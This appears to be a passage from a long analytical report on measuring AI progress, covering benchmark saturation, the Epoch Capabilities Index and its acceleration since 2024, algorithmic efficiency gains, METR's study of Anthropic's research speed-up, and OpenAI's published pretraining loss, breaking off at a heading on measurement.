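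Combined scores have the same problem. In October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis added two benchmarks to its index and upgraded three others. EconoTimes' *AI Index Update Bases 60% on Private Tests or Held-Out Answers* (2026) reported that private tests and tests with unpublished answers now make up 60% of the index. That should limit leaks, but a rise in scores from the old version to the new one could reflect changes in the tests as well as improvements in the models.

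Harder tests also take more work to build. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from the evaluation nonprofit METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the capabilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

Some early benchmark results looked even less regular than an S-shaped curve. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which smaller language models lacked and larger ones had. On some arithmetic problems, models in the GPT-3 family scored near zero until training computation reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, then improved sharply. If abilities appeared without warning, a smooth trend in computation would be little help in predicting what the next model could do.

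*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, a 2023 paper by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, replied that the scoring created the jumps. Many of the tests gave credit only for a completely correct answer. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a model has the same independent chance of getting each token right. As that chance rises from 50% to 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the chance of a perfect answer rises from 0.1% to 0.6%, 2.8%, 11% and 35%. Steady improvement on each token therefore produces scores that stay near zero and then climb steeply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit on arithmetic problems, the jumps largely disappeared.

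All-or-nothing scoring therefore explains many of the jumps, but perhaps not all. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on several tests, models did no better than guessing until their pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even with scoring that gave partial credit. The all-or-nothing score is also often the one that matters in practice, since a program with one wrong line may not run. A developer can see from a smooth partial-credit curve that a model is improving, but not necessarily when it will become useful.

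### Joining many tests into one scale

If each test covers only a few years, one remedy is to link tests together. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index rests on this formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

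- *Expected score* is the share of a benchmark's maximum that the formula predicts for a model, between 0 and 1.
- *Capability* is a single number for each model, and is its ECI.
- *Difficulty* is a single number for each benchmark, on the same scale. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
- *Slope* describes how quickly scores on that benchmark rise as capability increases.

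ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. For a model with an ECI of 150, the formula multiplies 0.21 by the difference of 4.6 to get 0.97, which gives an expected score of 72%. WeirdML, which asks models to write machine-learning programs for unusual data, has the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08, so the same model should score 59% on it.

Epoch AI estimates all three quantities at once from the table of scores. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models' scores link their tests. In June 2026 the index combined 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The index includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, so Epoch AI must keep adding harder tests to rank the newest models.

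The scale's units are arbitrary because Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and calculates every other score relative to those two. A growth rate of 14 points a year is therefore meaningful only when compared with another growth rate on the same scale. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but it adds that other things people care about may not rise at the same rate as the scores.

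Epoch AI doesn't use release dates or training computation to calculate the index, so a straight line over time would be a finding, not a result of how the index is built. However, the original paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), assumes that accuracy rises roughly in proportion to capability except where a test is too easy or too hard. A different assumption would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others.

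Scores near the maximum also cause problems here. The formula never reaches 100%, so Epoch AI records a perfect score as 99.9%. On a test with ARC-AGI's slope, a score of 99.9% puts a model's capability 33 points above the test's difficulty, while 99% puts it 22 points above. Tim H (2026) objected in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results. The choice of benchmarks also matters. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gets different values after adding benchmarks, removing eight that people find easy, and treating each thinking-time setting of a model as a separate model.

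Developers can also train specifically for well-known benchmarks, which makes their models look more capable than they are. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that developers who publish their models' parameters do this more. If so, the index understates how far those models trail the leaders.

### A faster trend since 2024

The index has not grown at a steady rate. Epoch AI fitted two joined straight lines to the highest ECI achieved by each date, using scores up to December 2025. In the best fit, the index grew by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 points a year afterward. The two-line fit beat a single straight line in 80% or 90% of 2,000 random resamples, depending on the criterion.

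The 90% interval for the date of the bend runs from March 2023 to August 2024, ending just before OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. The method may explain why the bend seems to come before the release. Two joined lines can't represent a sudden jump, so if reasoning models brought one, the best fit would get steeper before the jump happened.

#### Eight curves tested on later data

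Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, tested for a speed-up more thoroughly. It used four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time
- an index that Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks
- a similar index built from the second version of WeirdML

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each. In the formulas below, *t* is time and the other letters are constants fitted to the data.

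| Curve | Formula | Progress over time |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | One rate for reasoning models and another for the rest, with a possible jump |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet | May change pace at a date chosen from the data |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Speeds up very gradually |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rate rises by the same amount each year |
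| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p | Keeps speeding up |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Rate grows by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite on a particular date |

Epoch AI tested the curves on data not used to fit them. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured its errors on later ones. It then added one more observation, refitted the curves and repeated the process. The main comparison used errors over the six months after each fit. To test how robust the results were, Epoch AI removed single models, or blocks of 10% of the daily data, and checked whether a different curve then performed best.

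Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, because frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is. One version used only record-setting models, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two tracked the best score on each day, either holding it constant between records or drawing a line from one record to the next. All four versions led to the same broad conclusions.

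Three of the four measures sped up. The reasoning split, which gave reasoning models an immediate jump and then growth two to three times as fast, performed best across the ECI, time horizon and mathematics. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the study couldn't determine whether progress had switched once to a faster steady pace or was still speeding up. Those possibilities look alike over eighteen months but lead to very different forecasts for 2030.

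Epoch AI also made the reasoning split in hindsight, knowing when reasoning models had appeared and that they mattered. A forecaster in early 2024 had only the older trend and could not have told from the scores that a faster one was about to begin.

WeirdML scores showed no speed-up, and a single straight line fitted them best. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in recent reinforcement learning. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so its analysis could easily have missed a change.

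The other three measures draw mainly on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. That makes those subjects well suited to reinforcement learning, and developers have targeted them. The speed-up may therefore be smaller in work that is harder to check, which few of the benchmarks cover.

#### The trend to November 2026

In September 2026, Epoch AI updated the ECI analysis with separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The highest score rose 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and has risen 14 points a year for reasoning models. When the first reasoning models came out, their line was already nearly 5 points above the other, equal to about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning rate.

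Faster progress also means that models reach high scores on a test sooner. At 6 points a year, the leading models would take more than two years to go from 20% to 80% on a test with ARC-AGI's slope, and almost six years on WeirdML. At 14 points a year, they would take about eleven months on the ARC-AGI-like test and two and a half years on WeirdML.

The newest models have scored above the faster trend line. Epoch AI fitted that line to models released up to June 2026, and extending it gives scores of about 166 for September and 168 for early November. GPT-6 Astra scored 169 in September, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, at the top of the 90% prediction interval. Epoch AI changed its statistical method in between, but Bogaart and colleagues report that this moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 point on average. They also caution that Claude Fable 5.2 is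 a single data point.

### OpenAI and Anthropic sped up at different times

The industry's record combines the progress of several companies, which didn't all speed up at the same time. In November 2026, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argued that the speedup in 2024 happened at OpenAI, which then led the index for a while. Anthropic's models kept to their earlier pace until late 2025. Each company's growth rate roughly doubled once.

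Epoch AI's scores support the view that OpenAI and Anthropic sped up at different times. OpenAI's best score rose only 3 points in the 17 months from GPT-4 to the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, then 25 points in the 19 months from o1-mini to GPT-5.5 Pro. Anthropic's rose 20 points in the 19 months from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, then 27 points in the next 13 months, to Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's speed-up looks much larger than a doubling, partly because GPT-4 was so far ahead of its time that the next models improved little on its score.

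Forecasts depend on why progress has sped up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment of Anthropic, which found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. If so, better models could speed up research further. nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic belatedly got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had got in 2024, in which case the boost might not be repeated.

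Stewart (2026) reports in the October issue of *The Epoch Brief* that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding has soared, so help from AI should have sped up its progress too. OpenAI's best score rose about 15 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and about 17 a year from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. That small increase in pace fits nostalgebraist's explanation better, but this is a rough check based on a handful of models, and it doesn't rule out a growing contribution from AI.

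Other explanations are possible. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggested that an earlier jump, by Anthropic's Claude Mythos, might have been chance, or that Anthropic had been behind on the ECI and was catching up. Mythos also cost about five times as much to use, so Anthropic might have increased training computation by an unusually large amount, which would bring progress forward without making it permanently faster.

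### Is computation smoother than the index?

Training computation has clearly grown more regularly than the score on any single test, which must flatten as it nears the maximum. The comparison with the ECI is closer. The table compares straight lines fitted to the ECI scores of record-setting models and to the logarithm of their training computation. It divides each line's typical error by its growth rate, so that both errors are in months.

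| Records | Models | Typical error | Months of growth | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation, March 2023 to September 2026 | 5 | Factor of 1.5 | 4 | 0.95 |
| ECI, March 2023 to November 2026 | 20 | 3.5 points | 3 | 0.95 |
| ECI, non-reasoning models only, to February 2025 | 10 | 2.0 points | 4 | 0.79 |
| ECI, reasoning models only, to June 2026 | 13 | 1.2 points | 1 | 0.98 |

Over the past three and a half years, training computation has been no smoother than the index, even when a single line is fitted through the speed-up in 2024. Since reasoning models appeared, the index has been considerably smoother. Before that, it was less regular than "6 points a year" suggests. The record barely moved in the year after GPT-4, then rose 11 points the following year, even excluding reasoning models.

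The comparison covers only five models, and records can only rise, which makes both measures look smoother. But Epoch AI also seems to measure recent capability more precisely than recent computation, relative to how fast each is growing. The 90% interval for a leading model's ECI is about 3 points either way, or less than three months of progress, compared with about eight months for even a "Confident" estimate of training computation. However, the ECI interval leaves out uncertainty about the formula and the choice of benchmarks.

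Computation's real advantage is its long history, with estimates going back to the 1950s. Epoch AI's longest version of the index starts in December 2021 and is imprecise for its early years. Its 90% interval for GPT-3.5 runs from 104 to 122, a range that the highest score took about two years to cover at the time.

Companies decide how much training computation to buy. Benchmark scores depend on that decision, but also on methods, data and what developers choose to train for. GPT-6 Astra's training computation, for example, was nine to thirteen months behind the trend from GPT-4, yet its ECI was two or three months ahead of the line for reasoning models.

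## How much AI progress does a count of operations miss?

GPT-6 Astra could be behind the trend in training computation but ahead of the trend in capability because developers keep getting more out of each operation. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, which is any improvement in methods or data that lowers the training computation needed for a given performance. A count of operations leaves it out, because multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens gives the same total whether the training text is carefully chosen or mostly junk, and whether the model's design dates from 2019 or 2026.

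### Effective computation

Effective computation is training computation multiplied by the efficiency gained through algorithmic progress since a base year. Suppose a developer uses 4 times as many operations as it did a year ago, and its methods and data have become 3 times as efficient. Its new model should perform as well as one trained with last year's methods on 4 × 3 = 12 times as many operations. After a second year at the same rates, effective computation would be 144 times its starting level.

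The two growth rates multiply, so logarithms give each one's share of the total. The extra operations contribute log 4 ÷ log 12, or 56%, and efficiency contributes the other 44%. In the table, operations always grow fourfold a year, while the efficiency gain varies.

| Efficiency gain per year | Effective computation after one year | After three years | Share of growth from operations |
|---|---|---|---|
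| 2× | 8× | 512× | 67% |
| 3× | 12× | 1,728× | 56% |
| 5× | 20× | 8,000× | 46% |
| 10× | 40× | 64,000× | 38% |

After three years, the number of operations has grown 64-fold in every row, so even an exact count is not enough to determine which row is right.

The efficiency gain from new methods is hard to measure directly. An analyst would have to know how the old methods perform with 12 times the computation, and few developers use that much on methods they have already replaced. Researchers therefore estimate the gain indirectly, and their results range from less than twofold to about sixtyfold a year.

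### Why the estimates differ

The usual figure of about threefold a year comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 NeurIPS paper by Anson Ho and colleagues. They fitted a scaling law to more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023, letting each parameter and training token count for slightly more every year at a rate estimated from the data. They found that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain a year. They still attributed more of the overall improvement to larger training runs than to better methods.

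This approach assumes that an innovation helps small and large models equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 paper by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, found that assumption badly wrong. They trained small models with one innovation removed at a time and measured how much extra computation was needed to make up for its absence. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and others described in published work added less than another tenfold. The combined gain from 2012 to 2023 was therefore under 100-fold, compared with about 22,000-fold implied by the earlier approach.

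Most of the missing gain came from the switch to the Transformer from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. The Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run, so it barely shows in small experiments. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 6,930-fold gain by extrapolating to large runs. For small models, though, methods had improved by at most about 1.5-fold a year.

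In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought uses invented numbers to show how the scale of training affects a company's estimate of its own efficiency gains. A company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. It calculates that its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so efficiency has risen 3.3-fold. But if the company used the 2026 methods with only 10²⁵ FLOP, the 2025 methods might need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, a 2.5-fold gain. The two estimates differ only because the company also increased its training computation. Davidson thinks the difference is small in practice, since companies probably measure their progress every few months, before computation has grown much.

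Some methods improve efficiency only in large training runs, so efficiency would probably improve more slowly if training computation stopped growing. The factors of 4 and 3 are therefore probably not independent, and multiplying them gives only a rough estimate of their combined effect.

#### How quickly later models catch up

Another approach is to track how fast the training computation needed to reach a given benchmark score falls. An analyst finds the first model that reached the score, lists each later model that reached it with less training computation than any earlier model that did, and fits a line to the falling totals. For models from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI's computation estimates and scores from Artificial Analysis's index give a weighted average fall across scores of about sixtyfold a year, and a median of sixteenfold.

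The results for individual scores vary too much to support a precise figure. For models scoring at least 45 on the index, training computation fell 30,000-fold a year. For those scoring at least 50, it fell only twofold, but that figure comes from a line fitted to two models released five weeks apart.

Two models known for heavy use of computation, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, explain only a little of the result. Critics first suspected that these two had made later models look unusually efficient, but leaving them out lowers the average from 57 to 44 and doesn't change the median. Other objections are stronger. Later models are more likely to have been trained specifically for the benchmarks or on their questions. Many are also reasoning models, which need less training for a given score partly because they do more computation for each answer. Missing data probably bias the result too. OpenAI's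 o1, for instance, may have reached Grok 3's level earlier and with less computation, but there is no reliable estimate of how much it used.

Even a perfect version of this method would measure something different from effective computation, because followers have advantages that don't help the leader move ahead. They can train on the leader's output and copy its published methods, and they know that the goal is reachable. It is plausible that the cost of matching an existing model falls sixteenfold or more each year, but threefold remains a reasonable starting point for pretraining at the frontier. It would therefore be a mistake to multiply fourfold growth in operations by sixty and conclude that the best models gain 240-fold in effective computation each year.

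### Better data or better models?

Algorithmic progress includes both better model designs and better training text. Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the effects of the two in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public collection of text and a public recipe for building and training a model. They then trained models using recipes and text from different years, such as a 2019 recipe with 2025 text, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

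The 2019 text collection, OpenWebText, held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, public collections drew on the whole web and were far larger. Their makers also filtered them more cleverly, for example by training a separate program to predict which pages would improve a model. The training recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, a model whose developer published its full training method.

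Pretraining loss isn't a fair way to compare models trained on such different texts, so Patel and Han used ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data gave a 12.0-fold efficiency gain and better models a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains were mostly independent, since adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. If the gains multiply, the total is 44-fold over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. That is slower than threefold a year, as one would expect from experiments this small (GPT-6 Astra used about 94 million times as much computation).

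Patel and Han warn against concluding that research on model design mattered little, because its main value may have been to make large training runs possible. As models grow, the calculated changes to their parameters can become far too large or shrink to almost nothing, chips run out of memory, and training becomes very slow. Designers solved many of these problems, which don't arise in an experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

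The gain from better data may also shrink at larger scale. Poor text crowds out useful text in a small model, which has little capacity, but a large model can absorb huge amounts of mediocre text and still learn from the good parts. A large model also needs far more text, so a developer who filtered strictly would have to repeat the remaining text dozens of times, which works worse than using a larger collection of lower average quality. Strict filtering is even less attractive because leading developers train models on up to 100 times as much text as the Chinchilla ratio recommends, since smaller models are cheaper to run.

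The experiment included no synthetic data, which leading developers use widely. Patel and Han argue that if text written by models can't extend the supply of training data, the main source of pretraining progress will stall, because developers can only filter a fixed collection so far. They say they have no particular reason to expect this.

### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Models can also improve greatly after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A 22-point gain would have taken more than three and a half years at the rate Epoch AI measured for non-reasoning models, which was 6 points a year.

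Reinforcement learning rewards a model for solving problems, which teaches useful behaviour more directly than predicting text does. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things, in this stage of training. Older estimates of training computation usually left out reinforcement learning, at a time when everything after pretraining used only about 1% of the total.

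The low starting point also let developers expand reinforcement learning greatly with almost no effect on the count. Suppose a developer uses 99 units of computation for pretraining and 1 for reinforcement learning. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total from 100 to 109, a change well within the error of any outside estimate. A second tenfold increase raises the total to 199, and a third to 1,099. If each tenfold increase improves the model by a similar amount, the third takes 900 additional units to achieve about what the first did with 9. Progress from this source should therefore slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large part of the total computation, unless researchers also make it more efficient.

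A reasoning model also does more computation each time someone uses it, because it writes out reasoning before its answer, in which it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token it writes. With 100 billion active parameters, a direct answer of 500 tokens takes about 10¹⁴ operations. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the answer takes about 10¹⁶, a hundred times as many. The model's training computation is the same in both cases, because that count stops when training ends.

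Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without this reasoning, and in 2025 it scored about 50 with it and 41 without it on Artificial Analysis's index. A chart of capability against training computation would have two points for the model at the same amount of computation.

It is hard to say how much of the progress since 2024 came from reinforcement learning and how much from longer answers. Epoch AI notes that developers increased both over the same few months. The two also depend on each other, since reinforcement learning teaches a model to use a long chain of reasoning well, and that training is worth more if users will pay for long answers. If a company shifts spending from training models to running them, the drop in training computation can look like an efficiency gain, even though part of the expense has moved to answers that customers pay for.

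### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that progress can speed up without faster growth in training computation. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. Its main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also covered the company's unreleased models. On that index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9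 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) quotes METR as "confident" that the change was "not due to an acceleration in the scaling of training compute". Training computation was presumably still growing and may still have mattered, but METR found that it did not start growing faster.

If so, the rate of efficiency improvement must have risen by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. Effective computation is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency with which it is used. Only efficiency growth sped up, so it has to account for the whole change. She estimates that efficiency would have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before.

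The example of fourfold growth in operations and threefold growth in efficiency gives a similar answer. If the index rises by the same amount whenever effective computation multiplies by the same factor, doubling the pace of progress means that effective computation grows 144-fold (12 × 12) in a year instead of 12-fold. Operations still grow fourfold, so efficiency must grow 36-fold instead of threefold, which is 3.3 times as fast on a logarithmic scale.

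This calculation is very sensitive to the size of the speed-up, which METR could not measure precisely. The table applies the same assumptions to several of the study's estimates.

| Estimate | Pace of progress compared with before | Efficiency gain needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before the speed-up | 1.0× | 3× |
| Lowest result from other ways of analysing the data | 1.1× | 3.8× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× | 8× |
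| Main estimate | 1.9× | 28× |
| Highest result from other ways of analysing the data | 2.9× | 337× |

The low end of the range implies almost no change, while the high end implies that a year of research would let Anthropic match an earlier model with less than 1/300 of the computation, which is hard to believe. Some of the extra progress may have come from longer answers or from training for the benchmarks, which aren't efficiency gains in the usual sense.

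#### A jump or a faster pace

Training computation could still explain part of the improvement if Anthropic made one unusually large increase, because METR's statement might rule out only a faster growth rate. Todd had suggested such an increase for Claude Mythos before METR's study, because the model cost so much more to use. dprkay redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, and found that this also matched the data well.

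Mowshowitz accepts that scores for public models could fit a jump at Mythos with no later change of pace. The main evidence against this is that scores for Anthropic's unreleased models kept rising quickly after Mythos, which Mowshowitz argues rules it out. A jump combined with a smaller increase in pace remains possible, and would reduce the efficiency gain needed to well below 28-fold.

The lower estimate of 1.4 for models from all developers is a further reason for caution. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would exaggerate the company's later improvement, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, so small differences near the maximum have a large effect on the index.

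#### The cause of the speed-up

METR guessed that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, although it thought other factors had probably contributed when the speed-up began in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this guess because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny says the missing material includes Anthropic's estimates of its own algorithmic progress, which other researchers have to infer from benchmarks and public models. One Anthropic researcher quoted in the study preferred an explanation other than AI, but dprkay points out that Anthropic redacted that explanation too.

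OpenAI's data fit poorly with METR's explanation. Grendel1209 (2026) notes in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI researchers' use of AI coding tools has risen about 900% since July 2026, while the number of experiments per researcher has almost levelled off. If AI had doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI should be seeing a large benefit as well. However, AI could also speed up research by helping researchers choose better experiments rather than run more of them.

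nostalgebraist's rival explanation is that reinforcement learning gave a late boost, which would not require any help from AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, accepts that reinforcement learning made some of the recent progress easier, but thinks AI is contributing too. In either case, Anthropic got more capability from its training computation, and a chart of operations would not show this.

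### What a steady count can predict

A forecaster can use a steady trend in training computation to predict how many chips and how much money the largest run will need. Predicting capability from that trend also requires efficiency to improve steadily, and the evidence since 2024 suggests it hasn't. Reinforcement learning greatly improved OpenAI's models with few additional operations, and Anthropic's progress later sped up even though its training computation did not grow faster. The pace of pretraining progress may also have changed. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025.

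Counting only operations could lead to a large error even over one year. If operations grow fourfold, effective computation grows 12-fold if efficiency triples, but 112-fold if METR's main estimate is right and the whole speed-up came from efficiency. I don't put much trust in either number, but a forecaster who counted only operations would see fourfold growth in both cases.

Fixed thresholds, such as the 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU's AI Act, also fail to account for efficiency gains. If efficiency triples every year, a developer in 2026 can match a 2023 model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP using only 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than GPT-3 used. If the compute needed to match an earlier model falls sixteenfold a year, 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP is enough, close to what GPT-2 used.

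## Is prediction loss a steadier measure of progress?

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. Better methods and data usually lower it, so it captures some of the progress that a count of operations misses. Researchers measure it on base models, which have finished pretraining but have had no post-training.

### Scoring predictions

The table shows how to calculate the loss for two invented models on the sentence "I really like chocolate", which comes from Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026). Each loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the next token.

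| Text so far | Next token | Model A's probability | Loss | Model B's probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | really | 5% | 3.00 | 6% | 2.81 |
| I really | like | 20% | 1.61 | 25% | 1.39 |
| I really like | chocolate | 2% | 3.91 | 3% | 3.51 |
| Average | | | 2.84 | | 2.57 |

Some researchers instead report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so the loss is also called log-perplexity. Model A's perplexity is 17, which means its predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 17 equally likely tokens. Model B's perplexity is 13.

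Loss measures improvements too small to change whether an answer is marked correct. Model A gave "chocolate" a probability of 2% and Model B gave it 3%. Both would probably be marked wrong on a test of the single most likely word, but Model B's loss for that token is 0.4 lower. Loss is also precise, because a million tokens of text provide a million scored predictions, while many benchmarks have only a few hundred questions. Among models trained in the same way, loss follows scaling laws closely enough for developers to plan large runs from small ones.

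However, prediction loss depends on the text used to measure it. A model can get better at predicting computer code but not medical writing, and a single average hides the difference. *Paloma* (Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) therefore measures loss separately on 546 kinds of text.

### OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 base models, starting with GPT-3.5 from 2022. It tested them all on the same unseen code from its own codebase. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), acknowledged that competitors would learn from the figures where the company stood. He argued that a model's intelligence comes mostly from learning to predict, and that other methods mainly harness it.

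Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor, because good predictions make text easier to compress. A program can store likely tokens in short codes and unlikely ones in long codes. The three predicted tokens in the table would take about 12.3 bits to store with Model A's probabilities and 11.1 with Model B's.

In METR's analysis of the figures, Cotra and Denain fitted two joined straight lines. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. On those lines, it fell by about 0.12 in the nine months to mid-November 2026, compared with 0.07 in the three years before that February. A model that typically gave the correct token a 40% chance would reach 41% after a year at the old pace and 47% at the new one.

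The ratio depends on how the lines are drawn. METR gives a range of about four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Even a fourfold change would make OpenAI's loss less regular over time than the ECI, Epoch AI's combined capability score, whose growth rate roughly doubled around 2024. Loss changes steadily with training computation, but it changes steadily over time only if a company increases computation and improves its methods at a steady rate, which OpenAI apparently did not do.

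*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Mowshowitz's blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. On this reading, almost all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception. Loss then began to improve with GPT-5.3, in February 2026.

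Scaling laws would suggest that loss falls more slowly over time, because each tenfold increase in computation removes the same percentage of a shrinking reducible loss. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, effective computation that grew 12-fold a year would cut reducible loss by about 36% a year. If OpenAI's effective computation had been growing at that rate, a fall in loss of only 0.022 a year would mean that reducible loss was down to about 0.06. Loss has since fallen by roughly twice that 0.06. Unless the formula works badly for OpenAI's code, the effective computation of the company's base models was growing much less than 12-fold a year before 2026.

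### Why loss fell faster in 2026

#### Delayed work

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI was catching up. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw adds that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply the accumulated research and a large stock of underused chips in quick succession. gw estimates that five or six months separated Spud from the base model behind GPT-6.2 Astra, long enough for a large run of three or four months. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly right, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat".

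By a rough calculation, larger runs could account for about half of the fall in loss. GPT-4.5 used about 5.5 times as much training computation as GPT-4o, and its loss was 0.028 lower. If loss followed the Chinchilla formula from there, GPT-6 Astra, with 25 times GPT-4o's computation, would have a loss about 0.047 lower than GPT-4o's. METR's line fell by 0.09 between February and September 2026, so better methods and data would account for the other half. The estimate is uncertain because GPT-4o's training computation is inferred from benchmark scores and GPT-6 Astra's includes an unknown amount of reinforcement learning. Still, it is consistent with gw's account, in which delayed research and unused chips both contributed.

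Anthropic's loss curve, published in December 2026, provides a partial check. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. METR suggests the difference is partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. We would expect this if gw's explanation is right, since a company that had not stalled would have less catching up to do. But gw's explanation doesn't account for why Anthropic sped up at all.

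If gw is right, neither of METR's two slopes is a good guide to the future. Loss fell by an average of about 0.05 a year from late 2022 to November 2026. That average spreads the delayed gains over the years in which researchers did the work.

#### Help from AI

AI may also have helped OpenAI find better training methods, as METR thinks it has at Anthropic. If so, the fast pace could continue or increase. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks AI could contribute to a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027.

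The timing fits this explanation poorly. dprkay guesses that better pretraining methods take three to six months to show up in a finished model. If so, to cause the February 2026 break, AI would have had to greatly speed up OpenAI's research by autumn 2025. But OpenAI researchers' use of AI coding tools didn't start rising steeply until July 2026. AI probably explains more of what happened later in 2026 than of the break.

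#### Measurement

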